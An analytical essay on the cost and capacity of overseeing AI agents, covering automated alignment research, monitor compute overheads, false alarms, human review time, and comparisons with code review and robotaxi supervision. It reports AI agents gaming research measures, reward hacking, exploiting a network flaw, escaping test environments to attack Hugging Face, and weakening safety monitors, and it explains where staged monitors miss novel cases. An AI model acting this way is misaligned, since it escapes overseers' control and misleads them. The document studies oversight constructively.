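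If AI agents could invent better oversight methods, spending on compute would improve oversight as well as expand the AI workforce. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents the problem of training a strong model with labels from a weak one. They measured progress as the share of the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{result} - \text{weak model's score}}{\text{best possible score} - \text{weak model's score}}$$

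The best possible score is the strong model's score when it learns from correct labels. If the weak model scored 60% and the best possible score were 80%, recovering 23% of the gap would mean a score of 64.6%, and recovering 97% would mean 79.4%.

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two researchers spent seven days adjusting existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% after five more days, which took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. Their best method also recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding. But a test on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems produced no significant improvement. The agents had worked with two small models, and their methods may have depended on features of those models or their data.

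Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tried a broader set of problems in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Teams of Claude Opus 4.8 agents looked for ways to reduce ten known failures, such as deception and flattery, in small open models. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method for one failure, and together they covered seven of the ten. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to perfect performance, compared with 20% for the human researchers.

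The comparison favors the agents because they, unlike the people, could test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck probably contributed.

An agent cost about $4 an hour, not counting the computers that trained the models, while the researchers received $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one person's eight hours. The costs were closer in the earlier study. If its two researchers each worked eight hours a day at $150 an hour, they would have cost about $17,000, slightly less than the agents. The agents achieved a much better result in that study.

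Chen and colleagues also had a slightly weaker model help align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 158 on an index of general capability against Sonnet's 156. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the trained model scored 65% on an automated alignment audit, close to the released version's 72%. This is promising for developers who want each generation to help align the next, but the capability gap was tiny and the audit covered only ten known failures. Newer models have since replaced all the Claude models in these two studies, so today's agents may be better at this research and at gaming its measures.

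Some of the agents gamed their measures. Wen and colleagues' agents found shortcuts that raised their scores without solving the problem. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%, mostly by agents that resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result. However, Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and reviewed the suspected cases, so some cheating may have gone unnoticed. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

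The agents produced more methods than people could check by rerunning them, so each agent had to write a short paper describing its method before seeing the results. Reading all 1,601 papers for half an hour each would take about 800 hours. If the measures are reliable, people can save most of that time by examining only the best method for each failure. Human effort then depends on the number of problems rather than the number of attempts.

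This makes the quality of the measures the main constraint. Anthropic and Wen et al. both expect the bottleneck in this research to move from producing ideas to evaluating them. Success was easy to measure in these experiments, but many questions in safety research have no agreed score, such as whether an argument for a model's safety is sound.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, argues in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automated alignment work could mislead people even if no agent intends it to. Training rewards agents for work that reviewers approve, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. Agents with the same weights and training data may also make the same mistakes, as AI judges do.

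## What automated monitoring costs and what it leaves for people

AI companies already use AI systems to monitor much of their agents' work. A monitor needs compute for everything it reads, and it takes up people's time when it passes flagged cases to them, which is called escalation. Compute and people's time should be counted separately, because compute can grow along with the AI workforce but the supply of people can't.

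For one hour of an agent's work, the total is

$$\text{oversight cost} = r\,p + a\,m\,w$$

Here $p$ is the price of the compute that runs the agent for an hour, and $r$ is the monitor's compute as a share of the agent's. The second term is the cost of human review, where $a$ is the number of escalated cases per agent-hour, $m$ is the minutes a person spends on each case, and $w$ is the cost per minute of that person's time.

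### When compute gets cheaper

The ratio $r$ matters more than the price of running AI models, because a fall in that price makes both agents and monitors cheaper. If a monitor uses a fifth as much compute as the agents it watches, it will still use a fifth after the price falls tenfold.

People's time doesn't get cheaper in the same way. Suppose a company spends $1 million a month on agents and their oversight. Its monitor adds 20% to the compute, one agent-hour in 1,000 leads to an escalated case, and a person paid $60 an hour spends 10 minutes on each case.

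| Compute price of an agent-hour | Agent-hours per month | Spending on the monitor | Cases for people | Hours of human work | Share of budget spent on people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 83,000 | $167,000 | 83 | 14 | 0.1% |
| $1 | 826,000 | $165,000 | 826 | 138 | 0.8% |
| $0.10 | 7.7 million | $154,000 | 7,692 | 1,282 | 7.7% |

Spending on the monitor hardly changes, but the company needs about eight full-time reviewers instead of two days of one person's time. It can easily afford them, since they take less than 8% of the budget. Finding and training them may be harder, especially if the price of compute keeps falling.

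The ratio falls if a small model is good enough to watch a large one, and it rises if agents switch to cheaper models while the monitor still has to be the most capable model available. It also depends on how often the monitor reads. A monitor that reads a 100-step task once, at the end, reads 100 steps, while one that rereads everything before each new action reads 1 + 2 + … + 100, or 5,050 steps. Storing earlier calculations avoids much of this repetition, but the agent still has to wait for each check. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's monitor for coding agents works after the fact, and that a faster version might eventually check actions before they happen.

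### Published compute overheads

Anthropic screens conversations with Claude for misuse, such as attempts to get help with weapons. Its first Constitutional Classifiers, trained on examples generated from written rules, cut the success rate of attempts to get around the safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. They also added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, according to *Exstill* (2026). In the next version, a probe that needs little compute screens everything by reading the model's internal activity, and passes only what it flags to a stronger classifier. Anthropic estimates that this version adds about 1% to compute.

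OpenAI's monitoring for misaligned behavior takes much more compute. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead at roughly 20% of the compute being monitored, though this varies widely between workloads. The monitoring covers training and tests in which the company's stronger models use tools. It also starts with probes that take little compute and run on every piece of text the model produces. The cases they flag go to a series of increasingly powerful AI investigators, which examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers before any human response: probes, a reviewing model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation.

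With a fixed amount of compute, a 20% monitoring overhead leaves about 17% less agent work. If compute triples every year, growth makes up the loss in two months. The overhead doesn't stop oversight from growing as fast as AI work, provided the percentage stays the same. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI won't bill customers for the monitoring. This gives customers no reason to buy less AI work, but it gives OpenAI a reason to keep the overhead down.

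The much lower figure of 1% may not apply to misaligned agents. Both Anthropic's system and a similar one from Google DeepMind target misuse, according to *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of january 2026*. A dangerous request is often obvious from a single exchange, but an agent's misbehavior may become clear only after many ordinary-looking steps.

Still, probes that use little compute can detect some misaligned behavior. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what its developers intended. The researchers built probes that detect this signal in real time. If such probes work on many forms of misbehavior, OpenAI's overhead could fall well below 20%.

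### What screening in stages saves and loses

All these systems save compute by using the expensive check only on part of the work. The average cost of a check with two stages is

$$c = c_1 + e\,c_2$$

where $c_1$ is the cost of the first stage, $c_2$ is the cost of the second, and $e$ is the share of cases that the first stage passes on. *CT0* (2026) provides timings for three security tasks, which fit this formula closely.

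| Task | First stage alone | Share passed on | Two stages, average | Second stage on every case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 61 ms | 0.7% | 65 ms | 635 ms |
| Risky agent behavior | 81 ms | 9% | 133 ms | 568 ms |
| Java code review | 111 ms | 35% | 335 ms | 616 ms |

The two-stage check cuts the average time by 90% for phishing but only by 46% for code, because the first stage sends so much of the code to the second. A company can therefore expect to save the most time where most work is plainly harmless. Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites research in which a two-stage system achieved most of a language model's accuracy at little more than the cost of a probe.

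The second stage never examines a case that the first stage clears, so it can't catch a true case that was cleared by mistake. In *WebOverlay* (2026), a paper on finding pop-ups on web pages, halving the second stage's workload meant missing roughly a third of the true cases. The first stage ranked pages poorly there, so this is more a warning than a typical result.

*Escalate or Close* (2026) reports a similar problem with attacks on websites. When a small model called Jev screened all traffic by itself, it escalated 99% of attacks of a type it hadn't encountered in training. When a screen that costs even less to run first selected the most suspicious fifth of traffic for Jev to examine, the rate fell to 79% with one such screen and 19% with another. A third screen, based on fixed rules, kept the rate at 97% for that type but lowered it from 98% to 73% on recent real attacks. An inexpensive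 screen can thus look almost as good as the full check until a new kind of attack appears. This is discouraging for detecting misalignment, since the most worrying cases may be ones nobody has seen before.

The same study estimates that screening ten million requests a day with Jev costs about $93,000 a year, or 0.0025 cents per request. If a person then spends five minutes on each escalated request, at a cost of $5, human review costs more than the screening once about 50 requests a day are escalated, or one in 200,000.

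### False alarms

If real misbehavior is rare, most of the cases that reach people will be false alarms. Suppose a company's agents produce ten million trajectories (complete records of an agent's work on a task) and ten of them contain serious misbehavior. A monitor that catches all ten and wrongly flags only one in 10,000 harmless trajectories will produce about 1,000 false alarms, which people have to review to find the ten real cases.

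| Trajectories | Real cases | False-alarm rate | Alerts to read | Hours at 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,010 | 168 |
| 100 million | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,100 | 1,683 |
| 100 million | 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1,100 | 183 |

People will have ten times as many false alarms to read when AI does ten times as much work, unless the false-alarm rate falls. If AI work triples every year, the rate has to fall by two-thirds every year to keep the number of false alarms constant. More compute can help if it is used to run AI investigators that clear harmless cases before a person sees them. For example, suppose a monitor's alerts include about 1,000 false alarms and ten real cases. An investigator that dismisses 90% of the false alarms and mistakenly dismisses 10% of the real cases leaves people with about 100 false alarms and nine real cases. A second, equally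 accurate investigator would leave about ten false alarms and eight real cases, but only if its mistakes are independent of the first's.

Misuse filters can tolerate far more false alarms, because they usually refuse queries without involving a person. *Exstill* reports that Anthropic's newer system refused 0.05% of harmless queries in a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. Those refusals annoy a few users but take up no reviewer's time. The same rate would send 5,000 of the ten million trajectories to human reviewers. A company could instead let its monitors stop suspicious agents automatically, but each false alarm would then hold up legitimate work.

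Common measures of a monitor's accuracy can hide large differences in how many false alarms people receive. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) summarizes performance by multiplying the share of bad cases that a monitor catches by the share of harmless cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 90% of bad cases and clears 99.9% of harmless ones scores 0.899. If it clears 99.99% instead, the score rises only to 0.900, yet people receive a tenth as many false alarms. The score is useful for comparing models but is a poor guide to how many people a company will need.

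Some false alarms also come from vague definitions. OpenAI's staff looked at the errors in one test and found that the monitor often flagged behavior that was broadly suspicious but wasn't the failure under test. Monitors that could read the agent's reasoning were much more informative than those that could see only its actions, so oversight would suffer if that reasoning became less revealing.

### OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents

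In March 2026, OpenAI was monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding traffic with GPT-5.4 Thinking, its most powerful model at the time. The monitor read each agent's whole conversation, including its reasoning and tool use, and the company aimed to get the more serious cases to a person within 30 minutes. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the system had covered tens of millions of trajectories in five months and produced about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts. Many of these came from OpenAI's own tests. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, reserved for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming.

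That is about seven alerts a day. If each took half an hour, the total would be 500 hours, or 100 a month, less than one full-time job. If the number of alerts tripled every year, there would be about 180 a day after three years, enough to occupy 11 people. The volume of alerts therefore did not seriously limit the number of coding agents, and it need not do so soon.

The alert rate was at most about one in 20,000, but we can't tell how much of this low rate was due to good behavior and how much to the alert threshold. A company can reduce its alerts by raising the threshold, while wider coverage would increase them. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports that, in July 2026, the evaluation group METR judged 99.2% of internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, eligible for monitoring, but only about 75% to 94% of wider internal agent traffic.

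OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all internal use of tools, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's November 2026 publication *Managing frontier AI risk*. Employees who use Codex also generally have to use Auto-Review, which sends potentially dangerous actions back to them. This moves some of the human work from the central team to everyone who runs agents. It works best if those employees have the time and knowledge to judge the actions they receive.

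### How long people take to respond

An alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary takes priority over everything else. Under the rules OpenAI described in August 2026, the system pages the company's safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. A shortage of human attention should therefore slow AI work down instead of letting it continue unchecked.

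In September, an agent in training used a flaw in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitor detected this within 15 minutes, and a person started looking at it three minutes later, but staff took 2.5 hours to stop the work. Since review began so quickly, the delay came mainly from working out what had happened and what to do about it. Serious cases may therefore take hours of human time each, much more than the 10 minutes in the example above.

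Such delays matter more as the AI workforce grows. OpenAI has used as many as 10,000 agents on a single mathematical problem. In 2.5 hours, that many agents do more than 3,000 eight-hour workdays of work.

OpenAI can now stop the output of its research models within 35 seconds of an order. If a monitor detects that a model in the research environment has reached the internet, the work stops automatically. People no longer have to make the most urgent decision, but they still have to find the cause and decide when to restart. After the September case, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, until October 1. Acting on one real alert can therefore disrupt work far more than reading a thousand false ones, which gives a company another reason to prefer a high threshold.

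Frequent alerts also do less visible harm by taking time from other work. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Two-thirds of cyber threats still require manual resolution* that cybersecurity teams spend most of their time sorting alerts and gathering data by hand, which leaves little for actively looking for threats. If the same happens to the people who oversee AI agents, they will have less time to look for misbehavior that their monitors don't flag.

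### AI review of code at Anthropic

Anthropic uses AI to check the quality of its code, where problems are much more common. Code output per engineer there had tripled in a year, and human review had become a bottleneck. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) says that many code changes were skimmed instead of read closely, at least at companies that use Anthropic's products. The shortage of reviewers evidently didn't hold back all the extra code, since output still tripled.

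Anthropic's answer was Code Review, a team of agents that looks for bugs in each proposed change, tries to rule out false alarms and ranks what remains by severity. The share of code changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% before Code Review to 54% by March 2026. In one case, it flagged a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken a service's authentication, and the engineer said afterward that they wouldn't have caught the problem themselves.

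An automated code review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average, which would buy 6 to 10 minutes of a person's time at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their safety researchers. A company with 1,000 code changes a week would pay $15,000 to $25,000 a week for reviews. That bill would triple if the amount of code tripled, but the company could pay it without hiring more engineers, so in this respect the checking is accumulable.

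People still make the final decision on every change, so unless a company adds reviewers, its existing ones have less time for each line as the amount of code grows. The AI's comments help them use that time better but also create work. Code Review finds an average of 7.5 problems in changes of more than 1,000 lines. If an engineer needs five minutes to deal with each problem, those in 100 such changes take about 63 hours. That work is worthwhile if the bugs are real. Agents could make many of the repairs, but a person would still have to approve them.

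Engineers mark less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. This is far better than reading 1,000 alerts to find ten real cases, mainly because bugs are much more common than serious misbehavior. Suppose a checker flags 80% of faulty items and 1% of sound ones. If 30% of code changes contain a bug, about 97% of its flags are correct. If one trajectory in a million contains serious misbehavior, about one flag in 12,500 is correct. Success at reviewing code is therefore weak evidence that people could handle the alerts from an equally accurate monitor for misalignment.

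The 54% figure doesn't measure coverage either, because a good change may need no comments, and a change with comments may still contain a bug that neither the AI nor the engineer noticed.

### Misbehavior that monitors miss

The number of alerts doesn't show how much a monitor misses. If a monitor correctly flags 1,000 cases, there may have been 1,000 cases in all or 10,000. Fewer alerts could mean that agents behave better, that the threshold is higher, or that misbehavior has become harder to detect.

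OpenAI has checked its monitor against one independent source, the interactions that employees reported through other channels. The monitor flagged all of them and found further incidents. If employees had reported 30 incidents, for example, and the monitor had flagged them all, its miss rate for such incidents would be below about 10%, with 95% confidence. But employees report only what they notice, so the result provides little evidence about whether the monitor catches well-concealed misbehavior by an agent.

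Checking a random sample of the work that monitors cleared would avoid this bias, but a sample of 3,000 would almost certainly include none of the ten bad trajectories in ten million.

OpenAI therefore also tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and asks people to try to evade the monitors. These tests are much more efficient because every trial contains something the monitor should catch. Regardless of how much work the agents do, a team can run 300 simulated attacks, count how many get through, and repeat the test whenever the monitor changes. But the result applies only to the kinds of attack the testers thought of.

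## Agents per person in AI laboratories and software teams

OpenAI has published some of the most detailed figures on how much work agents do for each person at an AI developer. *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, covers OpenAI's research organization up to mid-August. A second *Research acceleration* report, published in November, includes figures up to October.

### Agent-workdays per researcher

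Before June 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organization ran for less total time than its people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts this to 24.8 agent-hours per eight-hour human workday, including agents that run in parallel and subagents, which other agents start.

About three agents would be active at a time for each person if they ran only during working hours, or an average of one if they ran around the clock. By October, average running time had risen to 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). More than two-thirds of researchers had average daily peaks of at least four agents running at once. If the August and October figures use the same definition, which they may not, running time per person rose by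 84% in about two months.

Dividing an eight-hour day by these figures gives the most attention people could have paid to each hour of agent work.

| Period | Agent-hours per person per day | Minutes of attention per agent-hour, if people do nothing else | Minutes, if people spend a quarter of their day on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before June | Below 8 | More than 60 | More than 15 |
| Mid-August | 24.8 | 19 | 4.8 |
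| October | 45.6 | 11 | 2.6 |

In spring, OpenAI's researchers could in principle have watched everything their agents did. By October they couldn't have done so even if they had stopped all other work, so they had to rely on monitors and on reviewing results.

Agent use also varies widely around these averages. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that employees at the 99th percentile of use were regularly running more than 60 hours of agent work a day by June. In an eight-hour workday, that leaves a person less than eight minutes to oversee each hour of agent work.

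Anthropic instead measures how much of its AI research and development work Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The Rundown AI reports that this share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. In one example, Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it, which was the only decision the engineer had to make. The 26% figure doesn't measure how carefully people make such decisions, and it is based partly on ratings that Claude supplied.

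### Running time, spending and useful work

An agent that spends six hours on a dead end adds as much to total running time as one that spends six hours solving a problem. A faster model that does the same job in half the time lowers the total.

Median spending on AI roughly quadrupled while average running time didn't quite double. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October, and daily use at the 90th percentile rose from more than $7,000 to $23,000, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). These figures use the list prices that outside customers pay, so they don't show what the work cost OpenAI. OpenAI gives possible reasons for the rise, including more activity, a shift to more expensive models and changes in how the agents operate. If a researcher switches to a model that costs twice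 as much, spending doubles even if there is no more work to check.

Useful work is the hardest of the three to measure. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, compared several charts from the November report. Agent use had risen about tenfold since July and lines of code per contributor about eightfold, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost leveled off. Computing capacity may have limited the number of experiments, or researchers may have needed time to decide which ones were worth running. The charts can't separate these explanations, so they are only weak evidence that human judgment is the bottleneck.

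Each measure also matters for a different kind of oversight. A monitor that reads everything agents do needs more compute as their activity grows. Code reviewers have more work when agents write more code, but the people who interpret experiments have more work only when there are more experiments. At OpenAI, the workload of code reviewers has probably grown much faster than that of the people who interpret experiments.

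Some checking happens only after the work is public. On October 6, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model, including formal versions of many proofs. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, and it made more corrections later that month. Counting the manuscripts on the day of release would have overstated how much work was finished.

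### How often agents need a person

OpenAI reported in September that, over the previous six months, more than half of successful tasks that would take a person an estimated four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. In November, the company reported how often agents succeeded without intervention.

| Estimated human time | Unaided success in March | Unaided success in October |
|---|---|---|
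| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents have probably become more reliable, but researchers may also have learned which tasks to give them, and OpenAI warns that the mix of tasks may have changed. For the September figures, an AI classifier judged whether each task succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. The November comparison uses an updated method, so the two reports' success rates aren't directly comparable.

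Better success rates don't necessarily reduce demand for human help. For every 100 tasks of two to four hours, the number that agents failed to complete unaided fell from 77 to 54, or by 30%. If researchers delegate over 43% more tasks, the number of these failures still rises, and if they delegate six times as many, it rises about fourfold. OpenAI hasn't said how many tasks its researchers delegate, but agent running time per person has grown almost sixfold or more since spring. Tasks have also become longer, so their number has probably grown less than running time.

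The successful tasks need checking too, because a researcher who receives 100 results doesn't know which 46 are right. How much that matters depends on the type of task. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded unaided in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. Monitoring a training run is a kind of checking, so agents are already taking over some of this work from people, though that doesn't mean they would notice a model with a hidden aim.

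We could use the fan-out formula to estimate how many agents one person can oversee if we knew how long agents run between interventions and how long each intervention takes. The published intervention rates don't include either duration, so a task with one intervention might have needed a ten-second answer or an afternoon of repairs.

Academic scientists provide a rough comparison. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analyzed more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists who used ChatGPT. The scientists followed up on about a third of their requests by asking for clarification, checking or revision. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request required more expertise. This suggests that people focus on the harder cases, as auditors do. But a scientist can also check an answer without sending another message, so we can't conclude that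 the other two-thirds went unchecked.

### How researchers divide their effort

OpenAI says that people still set research priorities, choose which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. High-level planning made up only a tiny share of what agents wrote in August. Agents had also taken over some of the help that colleagues used to give one another. Attendance fell at several teams' troubleshooting office hours, and one team stopped holding them. This frees some experts' time, which they could spend checking agents or starting more of them.

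OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks, much like the weak links in Jones and Tonetti's model. Interviews for the November report suggest that judging research is one of these tasks. Researchers criticized the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop", or careless AI output. They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas that OpenAI examined, but said Codex had helped produce important insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that their own advantage in ideas would last.

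The November report also estimates that researchers' contributions to safety and alignment, which OpenAI counts in workweeks, rose by 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any research area. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI attributed the rise to new hires, staff who moved into safety work, and the aftermath of a serious security incident in July.

That is a large increase, but agent running time per human workday grew faster, at least tripling between January and mid-August. Unless the research organization shrank, the safety effort available per agent-workday fell by more than 40%. OpenAI calls its tally a proxy for where people direct their effort, not a full count of hours. Safety and alignment work also includes research unrelated to checking the company's own agents, so hours spent on oversight could have grown faster or slower than 77%.

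Researchers seem willing to work with fewer colleagues if they can keep their agents. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep access to frontier agents for three months. The question was hypothetical, but if a team made that trade and kept running the same number of agents, each remaining researcher would be responsible for 9.5 agent-workdays a day instead of 5.7.

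### The pause of July and August 2026

In July, an OpenAI system escaped its testing environment and launched a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training in response. OpenAI says it discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure and, on July 20, temporarily shut down the container service, which provides isolated computing environments for training. It later restored the service with significant new restrictions.

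OpenAI also spent two weeks without running reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, on the latest models it intended to deploy. During the pause, it hardened its research environments, tested them with simulated attacks and extended its monitoring. Other work resumed sooner under stronger controls. Most of the reinforcement learning on Astra-class models between July 20 and August 6 was done to test the new safeguards.

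On August 7, OpenAI restricted Astra to more secure environments because of early evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the next week, reinforcement learning compute for Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while compute for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the reduction. These percentages imply that the Astra-class share of the compute in the analysis fell from about 25% to about 10%, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

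The pause is a case of oversight limiting AI labor, because OpenAI stopped work that it wanted to do until it had better safeguards. But the pause limited only the training of particular models, not the whole AI workforce. Agents' work in the research organization grew over the summer despite the pause, reaching 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday by mid-August. After August 7, the restrictions mainly changed which models used the compute. OpenAI expects future controls to have the same effect, since researchers will find other uses for compute that they can't use on a restricted model. Whether such a shift improves safety depends on how well the company oversees the work that replaces the restricted work.

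The cause of the delay also differs from the one in most growth models. OpenAI was short of secure environments and monitoring coverage, which its engineers could improve within weeks, whereas a shortage of experienced reviewers would take much longer to fix. More reviewers would not have closed a gap in the network settings.

Frequent pauses of this kind could still cause long delays. The July pause and the 11-day halt in September together took up about 25 of the 73 days between July 20 and October 1, roughly a third. The two differed in scope, so this doesn't mean OpenAI lost a third of its training.

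OpenAI paused some of its agents' work in July, but only after the attack on Hugging Face had done visible damage. Until then, the work had gone ahead without adequate oversight. EconoTimes reports other failures of control. In October, OpenAI disclosed that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior. In November, California sued the company over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped testing environments.

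No law required OpenAI to pause. On the day of its September report, its chief scientist argued that no laboratory had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

### Review in software teams

Software teams record every change to their code and most reviewers' comments, so they can compare output with review effort over time. Trellis, a company with four developers, published such an analysis in July 2026. It compared the six months before its developers began using Claude Code heavily with the months from December 2025 onward.

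| Per month | June to November 2025 | From December 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes merged into the code | 178 | 277 | +55% |
| Comments by human reviewers | About 119 | About 141 | +19% |
| Merged changes that a person reviewed | About 134 | About 168 | About +25% |
| Merged changes that nobody else reviewed | About 44 | About 109 | About 2.5 times as many |

Trellis published the two growth rates and the number of merged changes. The other numbers follow from its averages. For example, in the earlier period reviewers made 0.67 comments per merged change and 0.89 per reviewed change, so they reviewed about 75% of merged changes. In the later period, the averages were 0.51 and 0.84, which gives about 61%.

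Output therefore grew much faster than human review effort, partly because people reviewed a smaller share of it. About two-thirds of the additional changes went in without human review. Trellis describes these changes as low-risk work, such as documentation, internal tools and package updates. Concentrating reviewers on the code that customers run is sensible if the developers classify the risks correctly, but a faulty package update can also cause serious damage.

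The number of comments per reviewed change barely moved, while almost every developer's changes got longer. Trellis takes the steady comment count as a sign that AI-written code needs no more correction than human-written code. The same number of comments on a longer change could mean that the code is better or that reviewers read it less closely. Comment counts also don't measure time spent, so the 19% increase may understate or overstate the growth in reviewers' time.

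AI reviewers now write about half of all review comments at Trellis, up from 31%. At first, the company's own AI reviewer made about 1.9 comments per change, many of them useless, and developers spent considerable effort adjusting it. They gave it about 2,200 past review comments to learn from and identified 116 recurring patterns, some of which became fixed rules that need no AI. Most of that effort doesn't have to be repeated as the amount of code grows.

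Trellis also sorted 1,317 human comments by what could have replaced them. Fixed rules and automatic checks could have handled 11%, and an AI reviewer at most another 55%. The remaining 34% concerned matters such as new designs, the purpose of a change and knowledge of the business. If automation handled everything it could, and each comment took the same time, people could support about 2.9 times as much code with the same effort. If output tripled every year, it would outgrow that gain in about a year. The gain is probably smaller in practice, because a comment about design usually takes more thought than one about formatting.

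Even a small team can have a review bottleneck. One developer at Trellis reviews most changes to the user interface, and the company worries about overloading that person as colleagues use agents to work in more areas. Trellis's account covers only four people, and the company changed its tools, rules and projects while adopting AI, so it treats the results as correlations.

Larger surveys mostly measure trust. In Stack Overflow's developer survey, which the investor Tunguz cites, 84% of developers used AI tools but only 29% trusted them, and 66% complained of code that was almost right. Such code can take longer to review than obviously broken code because the reviewer has to find the part that fails. But trust ratings don't measure how long developers spend on a review or how many faults they miss. Distrust doesn't guarantee careful checking, since people skimmed many code changes before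 Anthropic introduced Code Review.

### The missing count of overseers

No AI developer appears to have published how many staff oversee its agents, or how many agents each of them covers. OpenAI's ratio of 3.1 compares agents' running time with the working time of everyone in its research organization, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. OpenAI's tally of safety and alignment work combines research with oversight, and its alert counts include the cases that reached people but not the number of staff available to examine them.

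The missing number of dedicated overseers could be small without making much difference to the total hours of human review. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers who each use 5.7 agent-workdays a day, and 50 other employees who only oversee agents. Each overseer must cover 114 agent-workdays a day, which leaves about four minutes per agent-workday. If the researchers spend a quarter of their day checking their own agents, they add about 21 minutes per agent-workday. Doubling the number of dedicated overseers would then increase total human oversight by only about 17%.

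Dedicated overseers may matter more for catching misaligned behavior than these hours suggest. A researcher mainly wants to know whether a result is useful and has a reason to accept one that looks good. Someone whose only job is oversight can investigate an agent that produced an excellent result by breaking the rules. To assess both kinds of checking, outsiders would need to know how many hours researchers and dedicated overseers each spend on it, how much agent work they cover, and what share of planted errors and simulated misbehavior they catch.

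## Robotaxi supervision and arXiv screening as comparison cases

Outside the AI laboratories, driverless taxi services and arXiv have already had to match human attention to fast-growing machine output. ArXiv is a website where researchers post papers before peer review and volunteers screen the submissions.

### How many vehicles each person covers

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes the kind of staffing figure that AI developers don't. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistance staff were on duty at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one person for every 43 vehicles.

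Each week, the fleet provided over 400,000 rides and drove over four million miles. Seventy people on duty around the clock supply 11,760 staff-hours a week, so each hour of staff time covered about 34 rides and 340 miles. Even without breaks, the staff could have given each ride an average of less than two minutes.

The figure of 43 overstates how many moving cars one person covers, because some of the fleet is always parked or charging. If the cars average 15 miles an hour when they drive, about 1,600 are on the road at a typical moment, or 23 per person. Keeping 70 people on duty all the time also takes almost 300 employees working 40-hour weeks.

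The Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) let fully autonomous taxis operate with no staff on board if the city government approves, but require at least one remote safety officer for every three vehicles. Local authorities may set stricter rules. At that ratio, a fleet of 3,000 vehicles would need 1,000 officers on duty, about 14 times as many as Waymo has.

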